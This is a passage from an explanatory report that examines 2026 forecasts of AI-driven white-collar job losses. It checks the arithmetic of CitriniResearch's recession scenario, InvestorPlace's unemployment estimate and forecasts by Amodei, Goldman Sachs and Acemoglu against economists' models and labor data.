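The shortfall would be larger because AI suppliers may keep part of their income as profit, and much of what they spend goes to chipmakers abroad. In the essay, Taiwan and South Korea prosper for this second reason while American consumers struggle. But dismissed employees would also find some other income, as the product manager does, which would reduce the shortfall. The example therefore proves that a firm can buy more AI while cutting its total costs, but not that the economy as a whole spends less.

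### The claim about discretionary spending

The essay also links layoffs to recession through consumer spending. CitriniResearch writes that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending, such as on vacations and restaurant meals, by roughly 3 to 4 percent.

Its own figures imply a smaller effect. If white-collar workers account for 75 percent of discretionary spending, the 2 percent of them who lose their jobs account for 1.5 percent, assuming they are typical of the group. Total discretionary spending would fall by that much only if they stopped theirs completely. If they cut it by half, the total would fall by 0.75 percent.

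The gap would close if the people losing their jobs were much richer than the average office worker. In the essay, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs, so 2 percent of them is 1 percent of all workers. CitriniResearch also states that the top 10 percent of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, which is about five times the average per person. If everyone who lost a job were in that group, and discretionary spending were equally concentrated, total discretionary spending would fall by 3 to 4 percent when they cut theirs by 60 to 80 percent.

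Estimates of rich households' share of consumer spending vary widely. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) gives a range of 47 to 65 percent for the top fifth of earners, with a central estimate of 59 percent. CitriniResearch uses 65 percent, the top of that range. The layoffs might also fall mainly on lower-paid workers. Dario Amodei's 2025 warning was about entry-level jobs, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites early signs that AI is affecting entry-level workers most.

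Fear is a more plausible explanation. The 98 percent of white-collar workers who keep their jobs do 73.5 percent of discretionary spending. If they cut their own spending by 2 to 3.4 percent, the total fall would grow from 1.5 percent to 3 to 4 percent. People who expect to lose their jobs could easily cut that much, and CitriniResearch describes them saving more. But spending cut out of fear can recover quickly if the layoffs stop, whereas CitriniResearch treats the damage as structural.

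The difference becomes large as layoffs mount. If the roughly ten million extra unemployed people in the scenario had all held white-collar jobs, about 12 percent of those jobs would be lost. At CitriniResearch's ratio, discretionary spending would then fall by 18 to 25 percent. It would fall by no more than about 9 percent if the losses were spread evenly among white-collar workers and everyone else kept spending as before.

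### Citadel Securities' reply

*The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Frank Flight's (2026) reply for Citadel Securities, opens with the 11 percent rise in job postings for software engineers. AI tools were strongest at programming, so programmers should have been among the first workers hurt. The rise is good evidence that employers still wanted them in February 2026. It does not contradict CitriniResearch's forecast, which puts the collapse in white-collar postings at the end of that year.

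Flight's second piece of evidence was that daily use of AI at work was stable in the Real Time Population Survey of working-age adults. He reasoned that daily use would be rising steeply if AI were about to displace workers. But an AI agent that takes over a dismissed employee's work does not add anyone to the survey's count of users, and a few engineers could automate a whole department. Stable use still suggests that most employers were not about to make large AI layoffs in early 2026, because companies usually let their staff try a tool before they reorganize around it, but it is weaker evidence about 2027.

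#### The pace of adoption

Flight also argued that companies adopt new technology along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. Even if AI improved itself at an accelerating rate, companies would need time to reorganize, and regulators could delay them further. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* makes a similar argument, noting that human operators remained long after automated telephone exchanges became possible in the 1920s. The paper makes an exception for a few sectors, including software.

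The S-curve is a good reason to doubt the essay's timetable, but it does not rule out a crisis, because adoption can still be very fast in the middle of the curve. Chen's model of the displacement spiral includes an S-curve and assumes that companies eventually automate about 48 percent of all tasks. The danger in that model comes from companies reaching this level faster than people can find other work.

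The essay's assumptions about AI's abilities are easier to defend. In its scenario for June 2028, AI agents can complete research and development tasks that last many weeks. In METR's tests, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every four months since March 2025. If that pace continued until June 2028, the length would exceed 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. Companies that relied on such agents would still need ways to catch the half of the results that failed, which is one reason they adopt AI more slowly than it improves.

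#### The price of computing

Flight's fourth argument was that replacing white-collar work would take far more computing power than the world was using, and that the extra demand would push up the price of computing. Once AI costs more than a person for a given task, companies have no reason to replace the person. This could slow the spiral that supposedly had no brake.

How soon the brake would work depends on which of the essay's prices for AI is right. CitriniResearch writes that an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of the $180,000 product manager. That is $2,400 a year, so computing would have to become 75 times more expensive to match her salary. But in the example of the $100 million payroll, the firm pays $15 million for additional AI to replace $30 million of salaries, so the saving disappears if the price of AI doubles. In the essay, the cost of using AI also falls as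 smaller models run on phones and laptops. That would weaken the brake, although the large agents that replace office staff would still depend on data centers.

#### The accounting identity

Flight's last main argument was that output cannot surge while total demand collapses. In national accounting, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, always equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise too.

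He is right, but the rule applies only to the essay's boom. In CitriniResearch's scenario, output grows fast in late 2026, when investment in data centers is also high, so the accounts can balance. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has fallen for two consecutive quarters. Output and spending then decline together, as they do in any recession, so the rule still holds.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, pointed out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. Whoever owns the chips in North Dakota earns the money that the Manhattan workers used to earn. Ghost GDP therefore cannot be output that becomes nobody's income, but it can be output that enriches owners rather than workers. Chen uses this second sense, defining Ghost GDP as the growth of output minus the growth of total labor income. If output grows 5 percent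 and labor income grows 1 percent, Ghost GDP is 4 percentage points.

By that definition, it is not new. CitriniResearch puts labor's share of GDP at 64 percent in 1974 and 56 percent in 2024, and the US economy grew over those fifty years. The speed would be new, because in the essay's scenario the share falls another ten points, to 46 percent, in only four years.

Ten percent of US GDP is about $3 trillion a year. If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, moving that much income from workers to owners reduces consumption by 7 percent of GDP, or more than $2 trillion. Albrecht thought the essay had answered its own question by describing technology companies' investment of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers. But in CitriniResearch's scenario, the largest of these companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter in 2027, and Flight put AI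 investment in 2026 at $650 billion, or about $160 billion a quarter. Annual AI investment would therefore grow by at most about $150 billion from 2026 to 2027, far too little to replace the lost consumption. Lower prices, other kinds of investment or government spending would have to make up most of the difference.

### Lower prices, debt and other work

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thought that if AI made some services much cheaper, people who work in other sectors could buy more with the same pay. He could not think of a new technology that had caused an economic crisis by disrupting an industry. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

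The journalist Josh Barro illustrated the argument with two married nurses who keep their jobs and pay less for insurance and vacations because of the same shopping agents that ruin middlemen in the essay. Citrini Research describes these savings at length but hardly considers what people would do with them. This omission matters most for the 2 to 3 percent card fee and the commissions on houses, where customers keep nearly every dollar that businesses lose.

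Krugman said AI could cause a recession only if the companies and workers it harmed were so deeply in debt that they had to cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He said there was no evidence for this. CitriniResearch does offer a reason to expect it, since a well-paid borrower whose income halves still has the same mortgage. In the essay, some households keep up their payments in 2027 only by giving up all discretionary spending.

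But most of the financial trouble comes too late to have caused the recession. The economy is already shrinking by the second quarter of 2027, but software loans don't begin to default until the third quarter, and mortgages don't come into doubt until 2028. Defaults could deepen the slump, as they did after 2007, but its start depends on the weaker argument that layoffs reduce total spending.

CitriniResearch admits that earlier technologies created new work. It cites cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. But it argues that AI is different because AI could do the new jobs too. Albrecht replied with comparative advantage, the principle that people should do whatever they are least bad at. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at caring for patients. AI gives up 10 units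 of coding for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense to leave the care to people, even though AI is better at both.

Comparative advantage guarantees that some work is worth leaving to people, but that work may not pay well, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. The Uber driver who used to earn $180,000 illustrates comparative advantage as much as displacement. The argument also assumes that AI capacity is scarce. If companies can cheaply add enough of it to do both the coding and the care, competition from AI will hold down what people can earn for either.

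How many displaced workers stay unemployed depends on how quickly pay falls. If it falls quickly, most find worse jobs and unemployment need not reach 10.2 percent. CitriniResearch's scenario combines falling real wages throughout the economy with very high unemployment, which is possible but requires an explanation of why even lower pay would not create more jobs. The most obvious explanation is that employers cannot sell enough to need more workers, so the argument again depends on total demand.

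The economist Tyler Cowen questioned why the owners of AI would receive all the gains. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), he suggested that the gains might go instead to regions with energy and data centers, and that people might be too slow to move there. He considered this a real problem but nothing like the collapse Citrini imagined.

Some commentators were more sympathetic. Fortune (2026) quoted the strategist Albert Edwards, who believed that real incomes had already stopped growing and that Americans had kept spending only by saving less. He expected consumption to stall or fall once their saving rate stopped falling. If he is right, the economy was already vulnerable to a fall in white-collar pay. His argument also means that a drop in consumer spending in 2027 would not by itself confirm the essay's scenario, because it could happen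 without AI replacing anyone.

### Whether automation can reduce total demand

In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith separated the essay's claim about which companies and jobs AI will disrupt from its claim that this disruption will cause a recession. He took no side on the first. He complained that CitriniResearch had no explicit economic model for the second, so readers could not see why the economy crashes. He could think of two vaguely plausible ways for this to happen but considered neither very likely. Several economists have since tried to supply a model, and Imas had published his before the essay appeared.

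Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas asked why companies would keep dismissing workers if they could all see that it would hurt their sales. They cite Block's layoffs as a sign that companies are moving toward this. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and AI can do the job for $30,000. Under the paper's illustrative values, the worker replaces 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products. Dismissing the worker therefore costs the industry $35,000 in sales. If the industry consists of ten equal companies, the one that dismissed the worker loses only $3,500 of those sales. It saves $70,000 by using AI instead, so it profits as long as installing the AI costs less than $66,500. The ten companies together lose money if installation costs more than $35,000.

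Competition makes the problem worse in this model, because each company bears a smaller share of the damage when there are more of them. When there are very many companies, they automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct this. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would support living standards but would not change any company's incentive to replace workers.

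The model assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. That share is far too high for most real industries, though it is more plausible if the "industry" is a large part of the economy. The basic version also assumes that business owners spend nothing on those products. The paper later relaxes this second assumption and still finds too much automation.

More importantly, their model contains no spiral. Each company's best choice is the same however much its rivals automate, so weaker sales do not make anyone lay off more workers. Companies automate too much, then stop when further installation costs more than it saves. CitriniResearch's spiral also requires falling sales to push companies to buy AI they would not otherwise have bought. Managers may well avoid painful changes until profits fall, as ServiceNow does in the essay. But if AI is as cheap and capable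 as CitriniResearch supposes, companies would have reason to buy it even while sales were strong.

Chen assumes this step and considers three possible outcomes. In the first, new kinds of work appear at least as fast as AI removes old ones, and labor's share of income does not fall. In the second, the share falls and settles at a lower level. In the third, the spiral outweighs every other effect, and the share falls toward zero unless governments act. Chen calls the paper a stress test rather than a forecast. The short proof in its March version does not support the boundary between the second and third outcomes. In the printed equation, faster displacement makes labor's share more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes from it. The paper therefore describes a possible explosive spiral without establishing when it would occur.

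Imas studies a simpler mechanism. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where each person wants only a limited amount of fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The owners want only 200 items a day between them, so machines that could produce 10,000 sit mostly idle.

In his numerical version, labor starts with 60 percent of income. When AI cuts this to 5 percent, GDP falls by nearly 48 percent, because the income has moved to people who spend little of it. CitriniResearch supposes a much smaller change, from 56 to 46 percent. With those shares and the same small boost to consumption from lower prices, Imas's formula gives a fall in GDP of about 10 percent, which would be a severe recession.

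But the calculation leaves out investment, so every dollar that owners save disappears from the economy. In reality, more saving tends to lower interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and build. Imas found that demand can still collapse if interest rates cannot fall far enough, but he considered this unlikely. He expected new products to give owners more to buy and governments to step in before the economy shrank. He has since become director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind.

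*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) compares what happens when policymakers respond and when they don't. In its numerical example, AI raises the share of income going to owners of capital from 40 to 43 percent and enables the economy to produce 10 percent more. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output eventually falls by about 7 percent because workers have less to spend and companies invest less. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output rises by 10 percent, and workers' consumption falls at first but later exceeds its original level.

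This contradicts the claim in Flight's reply that a lasting fall in demand would require the near-total replacement of human labor and extremely weak efforts at redistribution. In this example, a shift of only 3 percent of national income is enough if the central bank does not respond. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump.

The result also counts against CitriniResearch's claim that lower interest rates cannot repair an economy in which AI has made human intelligence less valuable. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the central bank can turn the slump into a boom, although this may raise inflation at first and interest rates may later reach zero. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor to help.

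Automation can therefore reduce total demand in theory, and Krugman was too quick to deny it. But the fall lasts only if policymakers fail to replace the lost spending, so the scenario is a warning about policy at least as much as about AI. The essay's figures put the gap at about 7 percent of GDP, and Citrini Research notes that the federal government ran deficits of 15 percent during the pandemic. A gridlocked Congress could act late, but for the crisis to reach its June 2028 stage, both Congress and the central bank would have to do too little for more than a year of recession, in the run-up to a presidential election.

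### The essay's dated markers for late 2026

The essay includes several developments that readers could check before the end of 2026.

| Date in the essay | Development |
|---|---|
| By October 2026 | The S&P 500 is close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq, another US share index, is above 30,000 |
| October 2026 | ServiceNow's growth in new contract value slows from 23 to 14 percent; it cuts 15 percent of its staff and its shares fall 18 percent |
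| October 2026 | US job openings drop below 5.5 million, down 15 percent in a year, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening |
| November and December 2026 | Job postings fall sharply in software, finance and consulting, while those in construction, healthcare and trades hold fairly steady |
| Last quarter of 2026 | AI agents can arrange a complete trip faster and more cheaply than any travel website |
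| Most of 2026 | Real wages fall for both white-collar and blue-collar workers |

CitriniResearch does not state an unemployment rate for 2026, writing only that it "did not blow out", but the figures for job openings imply one. With 5.5 million openings and 1.7 unemployed people for each, about 9.4 million Americans would be out of work, or 5.5 percent of the labor force.

Some of these markers would be weak evidence even if they came true. Share prices could reach 8,000 in an ordinary boom, and job openings could fall because of high interest rates or tariffs. The split between white-collar and blue-collar postings is more informative, because a general slowdown would normally hurt construction as well. The strongest sign would be white-collar postings falling sharply while output and profits grew fast, since companies in an ordinary recession cut jobs because their sales fall.

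## The calculation: InvestorPlace's 8 to 13 percent unemployment

In March 2026, InvestorPlace applied Block's layoffs to all American knowledge work and forecast total unemployment of 8 to 13 percent. It called 10 to 11 percent the "most defensible central case", which is close to the 10.2 percent that CitriniResearch reached through a story. InvestorPlace published few of its inputs, so readers have to work backward from its results to find its assumptions.

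### Three methods built on one company

| Method | What InvestorPlace supposes | Total unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-pandemic headcount | AI lets knowledge employers shrink back to their size before the pandemic | about 5 to 8 percent |
| Revenue per employee | Part of the knowledge economy matches Block's rise in revenue per employee | 8 to 16 percent, and about 12 percent if the gain is 50 percent |
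| Headcount cuts | Financial technology companies cut 40 percent of their staff and other knowledge employers 30 to 40 percent | 9 to 13 percent |

InvestorPlace described the pre-pandemic method as its most conservative, because most companies grew far less than Block during the pandemic. But it gave that method almost no weight in its final range, which starts at 8 percent, the highest result the method produces.

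The revenue method and the headcount method both start from Block's cut in headcount, so neither is an independent check on the other. InvestorPlace says Block had grown 174 percent from 3,835 employees, which works out to about 10,500. Dividing that by the 6,000 who remained gives 1.75, which matches the roughly 75 percent rise in revenue per employee that InvestorPlace reports. Like the jump in Block's gross profit per employee, that rise mostly reflects the smaller headcount, and nobody measured how much more each employee could do with AI.

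### Rebuilding the arithmetic

When output stays fixed, a productivity gain of g removes g/(1+g) of the jobs. For example, if 150 employees become 50 percent more productive, 100 of them can do the same work, so 33 percent of the jobs disappear. Block's 75 percent productivity gain removes 43 percent of jobs.

The official labor force was 170.5 million people in February 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026), so each percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. The next table converts the forecast into numbers of people, using InvestorPlace's starting rate of 4.2 percent.

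| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase from 4.2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 percent | 7.2 million | none |
| 8 percent | 13.6 million | 6.5 million |
| 10 percent | 17.0 million | 9.9 million |
| 11 percent | 18.8 million | 11.6 million |
| 13 percent | 22.2 million | 15.0 million |

InvestorPlace expects 15 to 23 percent of knowledge workers to be unemployed. It does not say exactly how many knowledge workers there are, but it probably assumed about 74 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 71.9 million people working in management, professional and related occupations in February, and another 2.0 million unemployed, a rate of 2.7 percent. If that rate rose to 23 percent, 15.0 million more people would be out of work, which is the increase needed to bring total unemployment to 13 percent.

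The low end does not fit as well. Unemployment of 15 percent among 74 million knowledge workers would bring the national rate to 9.5 percent. The rate would be 8 percent only if the knowledge workforce were about 53 million.

The group of 74 million also fits the argument poorly. It includes nurses and schoolteachers, whose employers have little reason to copy a payments company. But it leaves out 30.6 million people in sales and office jobs, including many of the clerks and customer service staff whose work AI is more likely to take over.

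With this workforce, cuts of 30 to 40 percent would eliminate 22 million to 29 million jobs. If none of the people who lost those jobs found work and all kept looking, national unemployment would reach 17 to 21 percent. InvestorPlace's result for the same cuts is 9 to 13 percent, so its calculation must leave out roughly half or more of these job losses. Some employers may not adopt AI, or some workers may find other jobs, but InvestorPlace does not say how much it allowed for either.

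InvestorPlace states a productivity gain for only one of its results, unemployment of 12 percent, which it bases on a gain of 50 percent. A gain of that size throughout knowledge work would remove 24 million jobs, but unemployment of 12 percent requires only 13.3 million more people out of work. InvestorPlace thought that perhaps 10 to 15 percent of displaced workers would move into AI-related jobs. If no other displaced workers found jobs, employers of about 63 percent of knowledge workers would have to achieve the full gain for unemployment to reach 12 percent. InvestorPlace mentions "realistic adoption rates" without stating them, but 63 percent is high for an economy made up mostly of companies unlike Block.

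### Total or structural unemployment

In the Block article, 8 to 13 percent is total unemployment, including the 4.2 percent who were already out of work. But InvestorPlace's *AI's “Gray Swan” Risk*, written by Jeff Remsburg in the same week, quotes Luke Lango as forecasting "8%-13% structural unemployment". If 8 to 13 percent of the labor force had lost their jobs for good, in addition to the ordinary 4.2 percent, total unemployment would be 12 to 17 percent, with 7.2 million more people out of work than in the original forecast. The Block article is also inconsistent, because it describes a scenario of about 10 percent "structural unemployment" a few paragraphs after explaining that its figures are totals.

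InvestorPlace also misstates AI's contribution, which it puts at roughly six to nine percentage points. Nine is about right for the top of the range, because 13 percent is 8.8 points above the 4.2 percent baseline. But the bottom of the range, 8 percent, is only 3.8 points above it. The six seems to come from the bottom of the central case, 10 percent, which is 5.8 points above the baseline. A reader who relied on the stated increase would think that even the mildest outcome meant ten million more unemployed people, when the bottom of InvestorPlace's range implies 6.5 million.

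Remsburg's article argues that job losses could provoke sudden regulation and that owners of data centers, chips and power plants would suffer least. Like the Block article, it ends with an investment offer, in this case a report on 119 companies and a tool for spotting stocks about to rise. The alarming forecast helps sell what both articles offer, and a figure of 5 percent would not work as well.

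### Changing the assumptions

Claudia Sahm's objection that Block is not representative applies to the 50 and 75 percent gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, gives typical productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent from experiments in real workplaces. If output stayed fixed, gains of that size would eliminate 13 to 23 percent of jobs. With the same adoption rate and share of workers finding new jobs, total unemployment would be 7.3 to 9.6 percent instead of 12. These experiments used earlier tools, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. But researchers usually measured gains on particular tasks, and most employees spend part of the week on other work.

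The economist Neil Thompson of MIT explained on a Goldman Sachs podcast why adoption takes longer than AI's progress suggests. A model may be able to answer a patient's question, but a clinic must first give it access to confidential records. The finished system must also cost less than the staff who already do the work, and it often doesn't when it has to be very accurate. Thompson expects large companies to automate before small ones and some tasks never to be worth automating. These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that 63 percent of knowledge work would change quickly, but they are little help in predicting how widespread adoption will be after ten or fifteen years.

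The assumption of fixed output is harder to defend, because InvestorPlace itself expects GDP to keep growing by 2 to 2.5 percent a year, or 10 to 13 percent over five years. If employers sell 10 percent more while each employee produces 50 percent more, they need 1.1/1.5, or 73 percent, of their former staff. They would then cut 27 percent of their staff instead of 33 percent.

Employment would stay the same if sales rose 50 percent. Demand for tax returns or insurance claims is unlikely to grow that much, since people need only so many of them, but many businesses would order more software if it were cheaper. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) describes this effect for jobs in which AI assists a worker. Each unit of output costs less to produce, customers buy more, and the employer may end up with more staff.

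The forecast depends most on how few displaced workers find new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished their position. Of those who lost management and professional jobs from 2023 through 2025, 65.3 percent were working again by January 2026. InvestorPlace's 10 to 15 percent figure includes only those who move into AI-related jobs, and InvestorPlace does not estimate how many others would find other work.

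The next table shows how InvestorPlace's 12 percent result changes with different assumptions about sales and re-employment. Every row uses the same 50 percent productivity gain, 63 percent adoption rate and 4.2 percent baseline.

| Increase in sales | Displaced workers who find jobs | More people unemployed | Total unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 percent | 13.3 million | 12.0 percent |
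| 10 percent | 12.5 percent | 10.6 million | 10.4 percent |
| None | 65 percent | 5.3 million | 7.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 6.1 million | 7.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | 4.3 million | 6.7 percent |

Re-employment affects the result much more than the modest increase in sales does. With both changes, AI adds 2.5 points to unemployment instead of 7.8. That would still be a serious slump, with more than four million additional people out of work.

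The 65 percent re-employment rate may be too optimistic for layoffs on this scale. It comes from a period of low unemployment, when far fewer people were competing for each vacancy, and some of those workers had three years to find a job. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that people who had lost jobs exposed to AI since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. A re-employment rate of 50 percent, which allows for these workers' greater difficulty and for a harder labor market, gives 7.8 percent unemployment.

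New jobs can also pay less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that only 49 percent of people who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the previous survey. The unemployment rate doesn't reflect these pay cuts, and it doesn't count other people in the survey who had stopped looking for work.

InvestorPlace also gives no date. It writes that the country could "soon" face these numbers, so the 4.2 percent unemployment rate for September 2026, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary Table A*, does not disprove the forecast. The timing also affects how high unemployment would rise. If 15 million people lose their jobs over ten years and each needs six months to find another, about 750,000 of them are unemployed at any one time, which adds 0.4 points to the rate. If the same 15 million lose their jobs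 within two years, the rate rises by 2.2 points. It approaches InvestorPlace's forecast only if most of them never find work.

### Competition and the new jobs

InvestorPlace's best argument is about how layoffs would spread. It lists Block's rivals, including PayPal, Shopify, Stripe, Adyen and Toast, and reasons that once one company has permanently lower costs, the others must match them or lose business. The same pressure would then reach banks and insurers, and eventually software, consulting, media and law. Even executives who don't share Dorsey's opinion of AI would have a reason to cut jobs if they feared a cheaper competitor.

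Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give this argument a formal basis. If AI is easy enough to install, their model becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself by replacing its whole workforce, but all of them earn less than if they had held back. Better AI makes this worse because each company hopes to take customers from the others, and these gains cancel out when all of them automate. Lower wages make people cheaper to keep, which can delay the problem but not remove it.

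But in the basic model, each company's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do. Block's layoffs would have shown other executives that a deep cut was possible, but would not have changed what was profitable for them, which makes this a weaker mechanism than a domino effect.

The pressure on Block's rivals is also smaller than a 40 percent staff cut suggests. Block's expected savings are about 8 percent of its 2025 gross profit. If it passed all of that on to customers, competitors would have a serious problem, but most could survive while they decided how to respond. They could also keep their staff and use the same tools to develop more products. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* reports that, in the bank's data, companies using AI to make workers more productive have tended to outperform those using it only to cut jobs.

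More importantly, the competition argument undermines InvestorPlace's forecast of who benefits. InvestorPlace expects profit margins to widen, the S&P 500 to reach as much as 9,000, and labor's share of GDP to fall from about 60 percent to between 45 and 50 percent. But companies feel forced to match a rival's costs mainly when that rival lowers its prices, and then much of the saving goes to customers, who can spend it on other things. If companies keep the saving as profit, their rivals are under less pressure to copy them. Both effects can happen to some extent, but more competition weakens the case for assuming that output stays fixed.

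InvestorPlace has a better answer to the claim that new jobs will absorb displaced workers. It argues that earlier machines left people with an advantage in creativity, judgment and complex reasoning, but AI is improving at all three, and robots may later do physical work as well. AI's progress since March strengthens this argument, although comparative advantage still leaves some work for people as long as AI capacity is scarce.

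*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), an October simulation, combines the two questions by letting employers fill new positions with either AI or people. The results depend on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. When a 1 percent price cut raised sales by 1.5 percent, human unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, close to the increase in InvestorPlace's 12 percent case. When the same cut raised sales by 4 percent, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases, but with the stronger response, companies grew enough to take on AI without pushing people out.

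The simulation suggests that a 50 percent increase in sales may not save every job, because people may not get the new positions. Even in the worst case, about 60 percent of the fall in human employment came from companies hiring fewer people, rather than from the dismissals InvestorPlace emphasizes, and most of the dismissed workers found other jobs.

### Other forecasts

The best-known forecast is Dario Amodei's. He warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He gave no calculation. With today's labor force, 10 percent unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed people, and 20 percent would mean about 27 million. If all of these people came from the half of entry-level white-collar jobs that were eliminated, the country would need to have 20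 million such jobs now for the low figure and 54 million for the high one. But 54 million is three quarters of all management and professional jobs, so 20 percent unemployment would require heavy losses among experienced workers too.

His forecast has since circulated without his name. Senator Josh Hawley, promoting a bill on reporting AI layoffs in November 2025, said that "experts" projected unemployment of 10 to 20 percent in the next five years. Amodei had given the same range and the same five-year limit. InvestorPlace then quoted Hawley, so the figure it printed is probably Amodei's estimate at third hand rather than independent support for Lango's numbers.

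Amodei has changed his emphasis several times, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. By the formula above, a tenfold gain removes 90 percent of the jobs if customers buy the same amount and none if they buy ten times as much, so this reassurance depends entirely on demand. In June he again warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He reasoned that Claude, the company's model, could not handle every task in any occupation the government catalogues.

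Daron Acemoglu, also an economist at MIT, predicted on the Goldman Sachs podcast that the net loss over five years would be less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs. He expects the losses mainly in routine office work, such as customer service, because most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use AI applications. If employment fell by the full 4 percent and everyone affected kept looking for work, unemployment would rise by 3.8 points to 8 percent, the low end of InvestorPlace's range. Beyond ten years he is less certain and expects larger losses if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers.

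Goldman Sachs has published the most detailed method for estimating AI's effect on jobs. Its economists estimate that AI could automate tasks that take up 25 percent of American working hours and would eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. They base their estimate of job losses on how technology has affected jobs in the past. According to the Miami Herald, each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology has tended to raise the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over the following two years. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), published within weeks of InvestorPlace's article, Joseph Briggs expected AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of workers over about ten years and add 0.6 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Fortune (2026) puts that increase at about a million people at its peak.

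By June, Briggs had raised his estimate of the share of workers displaced to 9 percent, or 15 million people. He kept the assumed productivity gain at 15 percent, so the increase reflects a higher estimate of how many jobs a given productivity gain destroys and does not assume faster progress in AI. He still expected unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Period | Result |
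|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI eliminates half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1 to 5 years | 10 to 20 percent total unemployment |
| InvestorPlace, March 2026 | Knowledge employers make cuts like Block's and few people find new work | None given | 8 to 13 percent total unemployment |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2026 | AI raises productivity by 15 percent and displaces 6 to 7 percent of workers | About 10 years | 0.6 points more unemployment |
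| Acemoglu, June 2026 | AI replaces some routine office work | 5 years | Net loss of less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs |

InvestorPlace and Goldman Sachs have similar estimates of how many people would lose their jobs. InvestorPlace's central case requires 9.9 million to 11.6 million more unemployed people. If 12.5 percent of displaced workers found new jobs, 11.3 million to 13.2 million people, or 6.6 to 7.8 percent of the labor force, must have lost their old ones. Goldman's estimate in the same month was 6 to 7 percent. Goldman projects a rise in unemployment about a tenth as large because it spreads the losses over a decade and assumes that nearly everyone eventually finds work.

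Briggs based that second assumption on the past. He said technology had created the positions behind about 85 percent of job growth over the last 80 years, and that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year while 29 million disappear. If job creation sped up by 5 percent, it could absorb everyone AI displaces. But Acemoglu pointed out on the same podcast that no economic law makes new jobs match lost ones, and InvestorPlace argues that AI will break the historical pattern.

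The ten-year period is also doubtful. In October Briggs reported that employers have automated routine jobs mostly during recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in such jobs held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

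A recession could therefore compress years of AI job losses into a short period. If half of Goldman's 15 million people lost their jobs within two years and each took a year to find another, AI would add about 2.2 points to the unemployment rate, on top of whatever the recession caused. This is several times Goldman's March estimate but well below the 5.8 to 6.8 points in InvestorPlace's central case.

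## Share prices: how investors reacted to the scenario and the layoffs

In late February, the market fell on the first trading day after CitriniResearch published its essay, and Block's shares jumped after the layoffs. People who feared mass job loss pointed to both movements because investors can lose money if they are wrong, whereas forecasters risk little by being wrong about unemployment.

### The fall on 23 February

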